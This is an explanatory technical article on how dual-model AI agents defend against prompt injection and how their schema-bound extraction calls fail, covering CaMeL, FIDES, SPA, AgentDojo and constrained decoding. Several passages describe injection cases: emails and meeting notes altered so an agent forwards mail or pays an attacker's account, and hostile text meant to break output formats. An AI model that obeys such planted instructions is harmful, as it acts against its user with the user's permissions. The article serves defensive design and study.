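# Structured-extraction failures in dual-model AI agents

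## How an agent divides work between a planner and an isolated reader

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a user's request by calling tools, which are functions that do things like search a mailbox, book a hotel or move money. Some agents divide this work between two models to defend against prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent should only read. The *privileged planner* receives the user's request, decides on the steps and tool calls, and never reads untrusted text. The *quarantined model* reads the untrusted text, has no tools and only returns values. Each value must match a *schema*, a machine-checkable description of its fields, types and limits that the planner writes in advance.

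The arrangement works only if the quarantined model can return usable values of the kind the plan expects. An *extraction failure* occurs when a request to that model returns no such value, and it may cause the user's task to fail even without an attack. Dual-model agents generally complete fewer tasks than unprotected ones. Extraction failures may explain part of the gap, but no published study appears to have measured how much.

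### How text becomes an instruction

To let a model use tools, the developer tells it to write a particular string whenever a task requires, say, a mailbox search. Ordinary code scans the model's output for that string, runs the search and puts the results into the next prompt (Willison 2023, *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*). Newer models call tools in a more regular format, usually JSON, but the cycle has changed little. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe it as a loop in which the agent appends every tool result to the conversation and queries the model again until the model writes a final answer.

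The agent is vulnerable because the user's request and the tool results end up in one stream of text, and a language model has no reliable way to obey one part while treating the rest as data. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarize recent emails about a project and send the summary to the user's manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to forward the top message in the mailbox to an outside address, and the agent carries it out with the user's permissions. This is called *indirect* prompt injection because the instruction comes from third-party content.

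Classifiers catch many such lines, but an attacker can keep trying until one gets past. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) therefore counts a 99 per cent detection rate as a failing grade.

### The dual-LLM pattern and its gap

The 2023 proposal keeps all untrusted text away from the planner, the model that holds the tools, instead of trying to recognise malicious text. Besides the planner and the quarantined model, it needs a controller, which is ordinary software. If a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the planner requests the email, and the controller fetches it and stores it as `$VAR1`. The planner then requests a summary of `$VAR1`. The controller substitutes the real text, sends it to the quarantined model and stores the reply as `$VAR2`. Finally, the planner writes a message to the user containing `$VAR2`,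 and the controller inserts the summary when it displays the message, so the planner sees only the variable names.

Willison allowed the planner to see the quarantined model's output in one case, when that model sorts a text into one of a fixed set of categories and software confirms that the answer is one of them. He called his own solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build and gives users a worse experience.

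Separating the planner from the reader blocks injected tool calls because the planner chooses its calls without reading the attacker's text, but it doesn't make the returned values true. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) models the dual-LLM pattern as one in which an injection can only corrupt an answer. A corrupted answer can still do harm, as shown by an example Willison relays from the developers of CaMeL, a later system. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and both Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. An attacker who can write in those notes can get the quarantined model to return a different address. The agent then takes exactly the steps the user wanted but sends the document to a stranger.

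### Three ways to build it

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, addresses this gap. Its planner turns the request into a short program in a restricted form of Python. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), the program calls the quarantined model like any other function, and an interpreter stores the answer in a variable. In one of Willison's examples, the program fetches the last email, instructs the quarantined model to return Bob's address as the type "email address", and passes the resulting variable to the function that sends mail.

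Every variable also carries tags that record where its content came from and who may read it. Before a tool runs, the interpreter applies a *policy check*, a rule that blocks a tool call based on the origin of its arguments or of the decision to make it. Being well formed does not make an address from an email trusted, so the check can stop a message to that address or ask the user to approve it.

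The type in that call affects how extraction can fail. Almost any text is valid as a free-text summary, even if the summary is bad, but when a program needs an email address, a number or a date, the quarantined model may return something the program cannot use.

FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues built, still runs its planner in a loop. The planner calls a tool, receives an edited version of the result and decides what to do next. Each piece of data carries a confidentiality label and an integrity label, which indicates how far to trust it. When a tool returns a piece of data less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Trusted fields of the same result stay visible.

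In FIDES, the planner has two tools for handling variables it cannot see. `query_llm` sends a question, some variables and an output schema to the quarantined model and stores the answer in a new hidden variable. `inspect` reveals a variable to the planner, but the conversation then takes on the label of whatever it now contains, and policy checks may refuse later calls. FIDES relaxes the rule that the planner never reads untrusted text, and tracks each time it does.

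When a user asks an agent to look through three emails and create a calendar event if one of them asks for a meeting, the planner first has the quarantined model answer yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planner sends a second query for the event details and passes them to the calendar tool without reading them. A policy can let the planner read the first answer because a single bit is too small to contain an instruction. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point with invoices. If an isolated model answers only whether a file is an invoice, a malicious file can at worst be wrongly classified as one, and the attacker could have got the same result by sending a real invoice. Limiting the answer to an account number doesn't give this protection, because an attacker's account number is also well formed.

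FIDES's developers describe *constrained decoding*, which blocks, at each step of generation, every token that would break the schema. They left it out of the planner they evaluated, explaining that most of their test tasks did not need it. They also instructed the planner not to ask compound questions. Each query returns one piece of information, so an invoice with four fields takes four queries.

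In *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), the planner writes one complete plan per request, before any tool runs. The plan is a JSON list built from six types of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, query the quarantined model, display something, branch, and loop. A checker traces the labels through the finished plan and rejects it if untrusted data would reach a tool that requires trusted input. An interpreter then executes the plan exactly as written. Nothing from the execution goes back to the planner, not even an error message.

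SPA also covers agents that keep results between requests. A user might ask for an invoice on Monday and say "pay it" on Tuesday. The planner then receives a description of the stored invoice's purpose and schema, and can plan a payment from that description alone.

### AgentDojo, and what separation stops

Developers have tested all three systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark by Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024). It contains 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: 40 in an office workspace with email, calendar and files, 21 in the messaging service Slack, 20 in travel booking and 16 in banking. One banking task is to pay a bill stored in a text file. According to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), the attack text appears where an outsider's text naturally would, such as in the body of an email, and blends into realistic content. The first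 version of AgentDojo paired the user tasks with attackers' goals to create 629 security cases. Girrens and Wang count 949 attacked runs in version 1.2.2.

After each run, fixed code inspects the agent's output and the state of the simulated accounts to decide separately whether the user's task succeeded and whether the attacker's goal did. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. *Utility* is the share of user tasks that the code marks as completed. The code returns only pass or fail, so a task that failed because of an unreadable date scores the same as one that failed because of a policy check.

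Many of the benchmark's tasks require the quarantined model to read text. Costa and colleagues classified the tasks by hand, and their percentages work out to 26 tasks that an agent can do by passing results along unread, 51 that need a quarantined model to process some text, and 20 in which the next step depends on what the text contains.

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) sorted the banking setting's 144 pairings of a user task with an attack. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or file read that the plan for the user's task will never contain, such as a transfer when the user only wanted a summary of recent transactions. Planning before reading generally defeats these attacks on its own. In the other 47, the plan for the user's task can also be enough to carry out the attack. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL without its policy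 checks, some attacks succeeded. With the checks on, none did, but the agent completed far fewer legitimate tasks.

Separating the planner from the reader leaves a loophole. One banking task tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, and CaMeL's planner responded by writing a small interpreter with a branch for each tool. Separation protects only against calls that the plan leaves out, so it offered no protection here because the plan included every tool.

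### One extraction call, step by step

An *extraction call* is one request to the quarantined model that contains a question, some untrusted input and a schema for the answer. SPA has the most explicit version, so the example here uses its format. In the example, an agent reads an invoice email in order to pay the invoice. The payment needs a payee, an account number, an amount and a due date.

The planner begins by writing the question and the schema. It has not seen the email and will not see it, so it has to guess what an invoice from this supplier looks like. The question must also explain itself, because the quarantined model knows nothing of the rest of the plan. SPA's rules for planners add that the schema must describe an object, list every field as required and forbid extra fields. A call that follows those rules looks like this:

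```json
{
  "type": "q-llm",
  "inputs": {"var": "email"},
  "prompt": "The input is an invoice email. Return the payee's name, the account number to pay into, the total amount in euros, and the date by which payment is due.",
  "output_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "payee": {"type": "string"},
      "account_number": {"type": "string"},
      "amount": {"type": "number"},
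      "due_date": {"type": "string", "format": "date"}
    },
    "required": ["payee", "account_number", "amount", "due_date"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "output": "invoice",
  "intent": "Get the details needed to pay the invoice",
  "output_semantics": "Payment details from the supplier's email"
}
```

When execution reaches this step, the interpreter replaces the variable `email` with the actual text and sends it to the quarantined model along with the question. A fixed set of instructions goes with every such call. It tells the model to use only the supplied input, to return exactly one JSON object that matches the schema, and to ask no clarifying questions. Suppose the email asks for 980.00 EUR by 15 October 2026. A correct answer is then:

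```json
{
  "payee": "Nordlicht Druck GmbH",
  "account_number": "DE89370400440532013000",
  "amount": 980.00,
  "due_date": "2026-10-15"
}
```

The interpreter checks the answer against the schema and binds it to the variable `invoice`. The planner has already written the payment step, which refers to the `amount` field of `invoice`. The interpreter looks up the number when it makes the payment and never passes it to the planner.

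The check covers only the answer's form. If an attacker had changed the account number in the email, the answer would still pass. It would be a *valid but wrong value*, one that meets the schema but does not match what the supplier would have written in an honest invoice.

The term "structured-extraction failure" is best kept for the narrower case where the quarantined model's answer does not match the source text. For example, a hidden line in the email or a plain misreading can lead the model to return a number other than the one on the invoice. In Girrens and Wang's own example, the invoice itself contains the attacker's account number, so the model accurately extracts false information.

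SPA defends against both by labelling the answer with the low trust of the email it came from. If the payment tool requires trusted input, the checker refuses the whole plan before the quarantined model reads the email. The user's bill then goes unpaid because of a policy check rather than an extraction failure.

The supplier's next email gives the amount as "1.234,50 EUR" and says "payable on receipt" instead of giving a due date. In German notation the point groups thousands and the comma marks the decimals, so the amount is 1234.5. SPA's plan language has no arithmetic or text functions, so the quarantined model has to convert the amount. "Payable on receipt" ties payment to the day the invoice arrives but doesn't specify that day. The planner wrote its schema without seeing either phrase, made all four fields compulsory, and included no way to report a missing field.

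## The ways an extraction can fail

The extraction call on the supplier's second email can fail in five ways. The quarantined model's answer may not parse as JSON, or it may parse but break the schema. The model may report that the email doesn't contain the requested information (a *declared insufficiency*). It may return a well-formed answer that is wrong. Or the answer may be exactly what the planner specified, but the next step needs something else, in which case the mistake is in the plan.

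An answer that can't be parsed or doesn't match the schema raises an error immediately, but a wrong answer in the right format does not. An agent making a payment, for example, would then pay the wrong amount without any error.

### Answers that software rejects

A program first has to parse the quarantined model's answer, which means turning the text into data with named fields. JSON parsers are strict, so an answer with all four invoice values right still fails if the model wraps it in a Markdown code fence, the lines of three backticks that mark a block of code. The parser stops at the first backtick, where the JSON should start with an opening brace. Parsing also fails if the model adds an introductory line such as "Here are the payment details:" or reaches its output limit before writing the last brace.

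An answer that parses can still break the schema. A model that copies faithfully from the second email might return this:

```json
{
  "payee": "Nordlicht Druck GmbH",
  "account_number": "DE89370400440532013000",
  "amount": "1.234,50",
  "due_date": "payable on receipt"
}
```

The answer has all four fields and every value matches the email, but it still fails. The schema requires a number for the amount, and `"1.234,50"` in quotation marks is a string. The schema also requires a date for `due_date`, so "payable on receipt" fails too if the checker enforces date formats. If the model had left out `due_date` because the email gives no date, the answer would have failed for a missing field.

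Planners can also set length limits and character patterns. If the planner had required an account number of two letters followed only by digits, the schema would reject the same number written with spaces between groups of four, as it often is on paper. A 15-character limit on the payee would reject "Nordlicht Druck GmbH". In all these cases the model has read the email correctly, but the plan gets no usable value.

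### Answers that admit a gap, and answers that hide one

The email doesn't give a due date, and an accurate reply would say so. SPA's fixed instructions tell the quarantined model to report failure through the schema when it can't answer, provided the schema has a place for that, but the invoice schema has none. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes Prudentia, a later agent built on FIDES, in which the quarantined model can instead return a fixed sentence, "I need more information/variables."

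The invoice schema requires the model to supply a date. The model might use the day the email arrived, which is a fair reading of "payable on receipt", or a date that appears nowhere in the email. Either date passes the check. A model that reads the German thousands point as a decimal point and drops the rest returns an amount of 1.234, which also passes. The agent then pays about €1.23 on a bill for more than €1,000.

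The invented date and the misread amount are valid but wrong values. A stricter type would not have helped, because the schema already required a date and a number. Requiring a number can even make the error harder to see, because the string `"1.234,50"` would have stopped the payment, while the number 1.234 lets it go ahead.

### When the plan asks for the wrong thing

SPA's quarantined model always returns a whole object, even if the planner wanted only one value. The payment tool wants a single number for the amount. The planner therefore has to write a reference that picks the number out of the object:

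```json
{"attr": {"var": "invoice", "path": ["amount"]}}
```

If the planner writes `{"var": "invoice"}`, it passes the entire object, with payee, account number and date, to a parameter that accepts only a number. Girrens and Wang's rules for the planner list this as an invalid plan. The extraction has still succeeded, since the answer matches its schema and may be correct in every field.

Before the run, SPA's validator checks that each step has its required fields and that the plan defines every variable before using it, but it does not compare types. The interpreter checks a tool's arguments only when it calls the tool, so it finds the mismatch at the payment step, after the agent has fetched and read the email. In this example both schemas exist before the run, so a checker could in principle find the mismatch earlier.

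A run can also fail when the plan allows for missing information but doesn't check for it. SPA's rules let the planner describe a nested object that may be null, JSON's marker for "no value", alongside a field that records whether the model found anything. For the second email, the planner could ask for `found` and `due`, where `due` is either an object containing a date or null. The quarantined model correctly returns null. If the plan then tries to read the date inside `due`, the run fails because null has no fields. Under SPA's rules, the planner should first check that the object is there.

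SPA's `exists` test treats only null as absent, so an empty string passes. If the planner defined `due_date` as a plain string and the model returned `""` for an invoice with no due date, the branch meant for invoices with a due date would still run.

FIDES avoids some of these errors by limiting each query to one piece of information. Its system prompt, which Kolluri and colleagues reproduce, tells the planner to state the expected type, such as string, integer or boolean, and never to access a field inside a returned variable. A planner that asked for all the invoice details in one query and then wrote `#quarantined_llm-result-1.amount#` would be using a name that doesn't exist. The prompt tells it to reveal the whole variable first, which can leave it unable to make some later tool calls. Prudentia's prompt also tells the planner to work out which types the next tool needs before it sends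 the query.

A planner must therefore select a field in SPA but must not do so in FIDES. Asking for one value at a time also isolates failures, so an unreadable due date doesn't prevent the account number from being extracted. In both systems the planner receives these rules as written instructions, which it may fail to follow, and neither paper appears to report how often that happens.

Some mismatches raise no error. Suppose the planner requests an amount in euros, but the payment tool expects cents. If the quarantined model correctly returns 980, the tool accepts it as a valid number and the agent pays 9.80 euros instead of 980.

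Fixing one kind of failure can create another. *BatchDAG* (2026) describes a system in which a model plans the analysis of company data. The planning model at first returned its JSON inside Markdown, the parser failed, and the system silently fell back to a one-step plan. Switching on the model's structured-output mode fixed the parsing, but that mode wrapped lists in an object, so the developers had to add a step to unwrap them. This happened to a planner's output, but code that expects a list from a quarantined model could break in the same way.

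### What 1,126 rejected answers looked like

*Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) gives a detailed count of the failures that software can detect. Verma tested nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026 on HotpotQA, where an answer draws on several facts, and FinanceBench, which covers company finances. In each run, the model first listed the people, places and other entities in the question and gave each an identifier. It then wrote down relevant facts, and finally answered the question.

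Every step had its own schema, written in Pydantic, a Python library that checks data against declared types and limits. The program gave the models the schemas only as text in the prompt and did not enforce the format during generation. The prompt also told them to return bare JSON without code fences. If an answer failed, the program sent back the error and asked again, up to three times. Including retries, the models made 3,997 attempts, and 1,126 failed.

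Verma's software gave each failure one main category. The invoice examples here are illustrations, not cases from the study.

| What went wrong | Failures | Share | The same fault on the invoice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| JSON inside a Markdown code fence | 681 | 60.5% | Correct details between two lines of backticks |
| Length outside the limit | 263 | 23.4% | A payee name longer than the schema allows |
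| Text that breaks a pattern | 126 | 11.2% | An account number with spaces |
| The schema returned in place of an answer | 38 | 3.4% | A definition of `amount` with no amount |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | 0.8% | "Here are the payment details:" |
| A value outside a fixed list | 8 | 0.7% | "Euro" where the list has "EUR" |
| Other unreadable output | 1 | 0.1% | An empty answer |

About 61 per cent of the failures did not parse, and the rest parsed but broke the schema. This split depends heavily on one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which produced 878 of the 1,126 failures and 640 of the 681 answers wrapped in code fences. Haiku fenced all 475 of its first attempts, against instructions. Of the other models' 248 failures, 41 were fenced, all from Claude Sonnet 5.

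Haiku also skews the overall failure rate, which is 28.2 per cent with it and 9.3 per cent without. Individual models range from 3.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 66.1 per cent for Haiku. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both failed on about 16 per cent of attempts, but GPT-4o mostly returned the schema itself, while Sonnet 4.6 mostly wrote too much.

No failure had a missing field or a wrong type as its main category, but the checking and sorting methods could hide both kinds of error. Pydantic ran in its default lenient mode, which converts types where it can and ignores extra fields. It would accept the string `"980.00"` as a number, while a strict checker would not. Pydantic also classified the 38 answers that returned the schema as missing-field errors, and only Verma's sorting rules put them in a separate category.

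The tasks probably mattered as well. The models mostly wrote the text for these fields themselves, so they seldom had to look for a specific value that might be missing, such as the due date on an invoice.

#### What the fences concealed

A fence stops the parser before it can check anything else. Verma therefore removed the fences from all 681 answers and checked them again. This time 327, or 48.0 per cent, passed. The other 354 failed, 327 because they broke a length limit, 26 because they broke a pattern and one because it lacked a required field. Counting these hidden violations raises the number of length problems from 263 to 590.

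Removing a code fence takes a line or two of code, and it recovered 37 of 41 answers for Sonnet 5 but fewer than half for Haiku. The original error message shows only that the JSON is unreadable, not whether removing the fence will fix it. An engineer who removed the fences and marked those failures as solved would be wrong about most of Haiku's.

The same effect can distort a comparison of prompts. When Verma added examples of correct and incorrect formatting to Haiku's prompt, fences fell from 49.0 to 25.0 per cent of attempts, while recorded length failures rose from 14.4 to 22.7 per cent. With hidden violations included, length problems barely changed, from 37.8 to 36.9 per cent, so the rise reflects overlong text that was previously hidden rather than a wordier model. The prompt test was small and its questions were not matched, and Verma draws no conclusion from it about which prompt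 works better.

#### Limits that reject good answers

Many of the length failures were only slightly over the limit. Sonnet 4.6 wrote notes of 251 to 315 characters where the limit was 250, and answers of 417 to 500 characters where it was 400. When Verma rechecked the same stored outputs against a schema with higher limits, all 18 of the model's length failures passed.

Patterns rejected accurate answers too. A GPT-5.6 model asked to make an identifier for a street address returned `888_7th_avenue`, but the pattern required a letter at the start. `building_888_7th_avenue` would have passed, but the task gave no reason to choose it over other valid identifiers. The pattern also limited identifiers to 31 characters, so Pydantic reported overlong ones as pattern errors. When Verma allowed digits at the start in a small follow-up, the first-character errors disappeared, but overlong identifiers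 continued to appear.

In a dual-model agent, the planner sets limits on extracted values before it has seen the text. A tight limit can have a security purpose, as with the yes-or-no answers in FIDES. But a limit that the planner guessed can reject a correct value, and nobody will have checked the limit against real invoices.

### How far the count carries over

Verma's figures cover unreadable answers and broken schemas, but not the other three kinds of failure. The study had no category for declared insufficiency. It did not score whether the values were correct, so an invented fact of the right length counted as a success. Since Verma wrote the schemas in advance to fit the pipeline, there was no planner to guess at a field or pass the wrong type to the next tool.

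The schemas included four checks between fields, such as whether a stated count equals the number of items in a list. None of the 2,875 answers that reached these checks failed one. Such a check could catch some wrong values on an invoice, where the items should add up to the total. JSON Schema, the format SPA's planner uses to describe answers, has no equivalent, and a SPA plan can't do the sum itself.

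The comparison is also limited because the models received the schema differently. In SPA, the programming interface constrains the quarantined model's reply to the schema, and Verma's set-up deliberately omitted this constraint. The prevalence of fences among Verma's failures is therefore a poor guide to SPA, and a better guide to an agent that states the format in the prompt without enforcing it.

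The text also differs, since Verma's models answered ordinary questions, while a quarantined model may read an email written to mislead it. An attacker who only wanted to block a payment could try to make the model reply in prose, without changing the account number. Some evidence suggests that surrounding text can disrupt the format. In *Decoupling Logic from Persona* (2026), small models that had to stay in character and return structured output in a single pass mostly stopped producing the structure after a misleading, persona-heavy conversation history. They typically continued in character, with the JSON missing or malformed. The experiment used small models and conversation history, which a quarantined model normally doesn't have at the start of a call, so it is a reason to test hostile emails but doesn't show how large their effect would be.

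A schema violation ends an SPA run, so the first-attempt pass rate would be the most relevant one for SPA. In Verma's study, 75.7 per cent of first attempts passed, or about 90.5 per cent excluding Haiku, whose first attempts all failed. Even one failed call in ten would be a lot for a plan that needs several calls, but these rates are for Verma's schemas without enforcement, and neither is an estimate for a working dual-model agent.

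### Why "75 per cent accurate" measures something else

The University of Waterloo's March 2026 press release, *Top AI coding tools make mistakes one in four times*, reports about 75 per cent accuracy on structured outputs for the most advanced models and about 65 per cent for open-source ones. If extraction calls failed at the same rate, even a leading model would get about one invoice in four wrong.

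*StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark behind the release, tests a much wider range of work, with 44 types of task in 18 formats. Some tasks require JSON or a table, while others require a working web page, a vector drawing or a diagram in LaTeX, and a second model then answers questions about the rendered picture. Jiang told the university that models do "okay" with text but really struggle to generate images, videos or websites.

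The release introduces the study by describing vendors' structured-output features, which force a reply into a set format, but the benchmark relied on formatting instructions in the prompt. The models it tested are also old by now. GPT-4o ranked first with a score of 76.02, and o1-mini scored 75.58.

The figure also includes partial credit, so it is not the share of answers that passed. For text formats, 20 per cent of each answer's score is for parsing and 80 per cent is for the proportion of required elements it contains. An invoice answer that parses but has only three of the four fields scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.8, although SPA would reject it for the missing field. An answer with all four fields but a wrong amount could score 1.0 if the test checked only for the field names, as in the example task that Jiang and colleagues print.

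Results are much better on the part of the benchmark closest to an extraction call. GPT-4o averaged 91.52 when it generated text formats from a description, against 65.39 for visual ones, and most of the models scored above 90 per cent on JSON. But the models were writing JSON to a specification and did not have to find the values in somebody else's email.

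## What constrained decoding fixes and what it leaves

Verma's failure rates and the StructEval scores both come from models that were told which format to use but could ignore the instruction. Constrained decoding blocks every token that would break the schema, so the quarantined model can't open its answer with a code fence or leave out a required field. It can still return the wrong amount, and sometimes the blocking itself causes the error.

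### How the mask works

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short run of characters, such as `234` or `date`. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it picks one. Constrained decoding adds a grammar engine, a program that tracks which tokens could still lead to a valid answer.

Before generation, the engine compiles the schema into rules it can follow mechanically. In the engines Verma cites, the result is either a finite-state machine, a set of states with the characters that lead from one to another, or a pushdown automaton, which also has a stack for keeping track of open brackets. Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, describe the loop that follows:

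1. The engine updates its state with the latest token.
2. From that state it works out which tokens may come next and forbids all others. This list is the mask.
3. The model calculates its probabilities as usual.
4. The software sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero and scales up the rest until they sum to one.
5. The software picks one of the remaining tokens. If it picks the end-of-answer token, which a correct engine allows only when the JSON is complete, generation stops. Otherwise the loop repeats.

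In symbols, if $p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ is the model's own probability for the next token given the text so far, the probability after masking is

$$p_{\text{mask}}(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \frac{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[x_t \text{ allowed}]}{\sum_{x} p(x \mid x_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}[x \text{ allowed}]}$$

where the bracketed term is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one. The ratio between any two allowed tokens stays the same. If the model finds a wrong digit twice as likely as the right one, it still does after masking.

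Constrained decoding can slow generation down or speed it up. On schemas for function calls, Geng and colleagues measured a median of 15.4 milliseconds per token without constraints and about 30 with the open-source engines llama.cpp and Outlines. Another engine, Guidance, took only 6.4 because it skips the model when just one continuation is legal, as in the rest of a field name. Outlines also took about 3.5 seconds to compile each of these schemas, and about 8 seconds for larger ones. A service that reuses one schema compiles it only once, but the planner in a dual-model agent may write new schemas for every request.

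### The invoice amount, token by token

In the second email, the supplier asks for "1.234,50 EUR", and the correct value is 1234.5. Suppose a weak quarantined model tends to copy the email's notation and has just written `"amount": `. The probabilities in this table are invented, and the table ignores optional spaces.

| Written so far | The model's probabilities | What the schema allows next | After masking |
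|---|---|---|---|
| `"amount": ` | `"` 0.6, `1` 0.4 | A digit or a minus sign | `1` 1.0 |
| `1` | `.` 0.7, `234` 0.3 | Digits, a point, an exponent or a comma | No change |
| `1.` | `234` 1.0 | Digits | No change |
| `1.234` | `,` 1.0 | Digits, an exponent or a comma | No change |
| `1.234,` | `50` 0.95, `"due_date"` 0.05 | The next field | `"due_date"` 1.0 |

For the German amount `1.234,50`, the mask first blocks the quotation mark that would have turned the amount into a string. It doesn't affect the choice between `1.234` and `1234.5`, because both are valid numbers. After `1.234`, the mask allows the German decimal comma, because a comma ends the field in JSON, and then blocks `50`. The answer contains `"amount": 1.234`, which meets the schema but is too small by a factor of about 1,000.

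With these numbers the agent gets 1.234 in 70 per cent of runs. If the model instead wrote freely and the software discarded every invalid answer, the wrong amount would appear in only about 10 per cent of valid answers. Each attempt would have a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.014 of producing a valid answer with 1.234, and 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 of producing one with 1234.5, so it would take seven or eight attempts on average to get a valid answer.

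The difference arises because the mask checks only the next token, so the model can choose the decimal point even though the likely continuation is illegal. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) calls this behaviour myopic. Grammar-aligned decoding methods aim for the second set of odds instead. Calculating those odds exactly is intractable for real models, so the methods approximate them by sampling.

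Geng and colleagues give a similar hypothetical case from a maths test. A model is about to write `89,000`, but the mask blocks the comma, so the model continues with zeros and writes `890000`.

### What the guarantee covers

If the engine enforces the whole schema and the model reaches the end-of-answer token, the answer parses and meets the schema. Code fences, introductory prose and values outside a fixed list then can't occur. Answers also can't be too long or break a pattern, two faults that together made up about a third of the failures Verma counted.

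When a schema sets a badly chosen limit, constrained decoding produces a valid but wrong value instead of a rejected answer. If the payee is limited to 15 characters, the mask forces the closing quotation mark after the fifteenth, and the agent gets "Nordlicht Druck" without the "GmbH". Similarly, a mask that enforces a date format makes the model output a date even where the source says "payable on receipt".

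The provider also has to support schema enforcement. *AgentTell* (2026), a study of web-browsing agents, accessed six models through the service OpenRouter. Both providers of one model, GLM, rejected requests for strict schema output, so the agent software put the schema in the prompt as plain text and didn't enforce it. *Can LLMs Reliably Annotate Bioassay Metadata to Improve Data Readiness?* (2026) compared models under three levels of enforcement. Open-weight models ran with a full schema and could not produce a label outside the permitted list. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.6 Flash ran in a mode that asks for a JSON object without specifying its fields. Claude Sonnet 4.6, called through Amazon Bedrock, had only the prompt. A developer who swaps one quarantined model for another could therefore lose schema enforcement without changing the plan.

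Constrained decoding can't stop a length limit from cutting off an answer. The mask only determines which tokens are legal, so the output can end at `{"payee": "Nordlicht Druck GmbH", "account_number": "DE8937`, which is a legal beginning but doesn't parse. In Verma's study, one answer from Claude Sonnet 5 came back empty after using all 4,096 tokens of its output allowance.

Constrained decoding also leaves the problem of refusals. A model may decline to process an email because of its contents, and some attackers could provoke that on purpose. If the provider returns refusals outside the schema, the extraction call yields no object. If the mask applies to everything the model writes, the refusal has to go into one of the fields, so the payee's name might be recorded as "I can't help with this". Neither Geng's nor Tenckhoff's study, the two main tests of enforcement here, has a separate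 category for refusals.

Checks that compare fields are also still needed. JSON Schema can't express them, so an engine can't enforce them during generation, as Verma notes. Ordinary code would have to add up the invoice's items afterwards.

### Schemas that an engine only partly supports

JSON Schema is a large language, and no engine that Geng and colleagues tested supported all of it. They collected 9,558 real schemas and used all but the smallest and largest to test four open-source engines and the structured-output features of OpenAI and Gemini. They recorded whether each implementation accepted a schema, then generated one answer for that schema and checked it with a separate validator.

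The function-call schemas, with a median of 21 fields, are the most similar to the schema of an extraction call. The large GitHub schemas have 100 to 500 fields. The table gives percentages of all schemas in each group.

| Implementation | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid answer | Large GitHub schemas: accepted | Large GitHub schemas: valid answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No enforcement | 100 | 90 | 100 | 13 |
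| Guidance | 98 | 96 | 60 | 41 |
| llama.cpp | 98 | 95 | 61 | 39 |
| Outlines | 99 | 95 | 47 | 3 |
| XGrammar | 100 | 93 | 69 | 28 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 89 | 9 | 9 |
| Gemini | 86 | 86 | under 1 | not reported |

The open-source engines ran with Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, so their rows are not directly comparable with the last two. Even so, the vendors evidently chose to reject schemas they couldn't enforce, and their output almost always matched the schemas they accepted. The open-source engines accepted more schemas and failed more often. Many of Outlines' failures were timeouts, since Geng and colleagues allowed 40 seconds for compiling and 40 for generating.

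For small schemas, enforcement raised the share of valid answers modestly, from 90 per cent to between 93 and 96. The software dates from late 2024 and has probably improved, but when a schema uses a feature that an engine does not support, the engine still has to either reject the schema or ignore the feature.

Geng and colleagues examined that choice using 43 of the 45 feature groups in the official JSON Schema Test Suite. Outlines failed to compile at least one schema in 42 groups, while XGrammar did so in only 3. But XGrammar let invalid answers through in 38 groups, compared with 8 for Outlines and 1 for Guidance. All four engines tested also blocked some valid answers.

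In a dual-model agent, an engine that rejects a schema with an unsupported feature is safer than one that ignores the feature. Rejection stops the run before the quarantined model reads anything, and the error identifies the schema as the problem. An engine that ignores the feature returns an answer that looks as if the full schema had been enforced, so the interpreter still needs to check the answer against the schema.

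That check may miss the same errors. The invoice schema defines the due date with `"format": "date"`, a feature that XGrammar and OpenAI did not support at the time. Under the JSON Schema standard, validators ignore `format` by default, and Python's `jsonschema` library does so unless the developer turns the check on. "Payable on receipt" could therefore pass both the engine and the validator, and fail only when the payment tool tries to read it as a date.

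### Enforcement on 995 emails

In *LLMStructBench*, Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026) tested enforcement on a task much like the quarantined model's. They had GPT-4o turn JSON records into 995 emails, including IT support requests, sick-leave notices and equipment loans, and checked the emails by hand. Then 22 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters had to recover the records from the emails. Every email contained all the information the schema asked for, so the models never faced a missing due date.

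Tenckhoff and colleagues varied what the prompt contained and what the software enforced. Each row covers 21,890 answers. The columns for wrong and missing items count every occurrence, so one answer can add more than one to a total.

| Prompt | Enforcement | Fully correct answers | Wrong values or extra fields | Missing values or fields | Failed answers |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Schema and example | None | 7,791 | 14,171 | 2,879 | 1,597 |
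| Schema and example | Any JSON | 6,800 | 15,792 | 13,506 | 445 |
| Schema and example | Full schema | 7,646 | 20,652 | 1,169 | 18 |
| No format guidance | Any JSON | 2,271 | 45,951 | 28,797 | 726 |
| No format guidance | Full schema | 6,129 | 28,903 | 1,242 | 135 |

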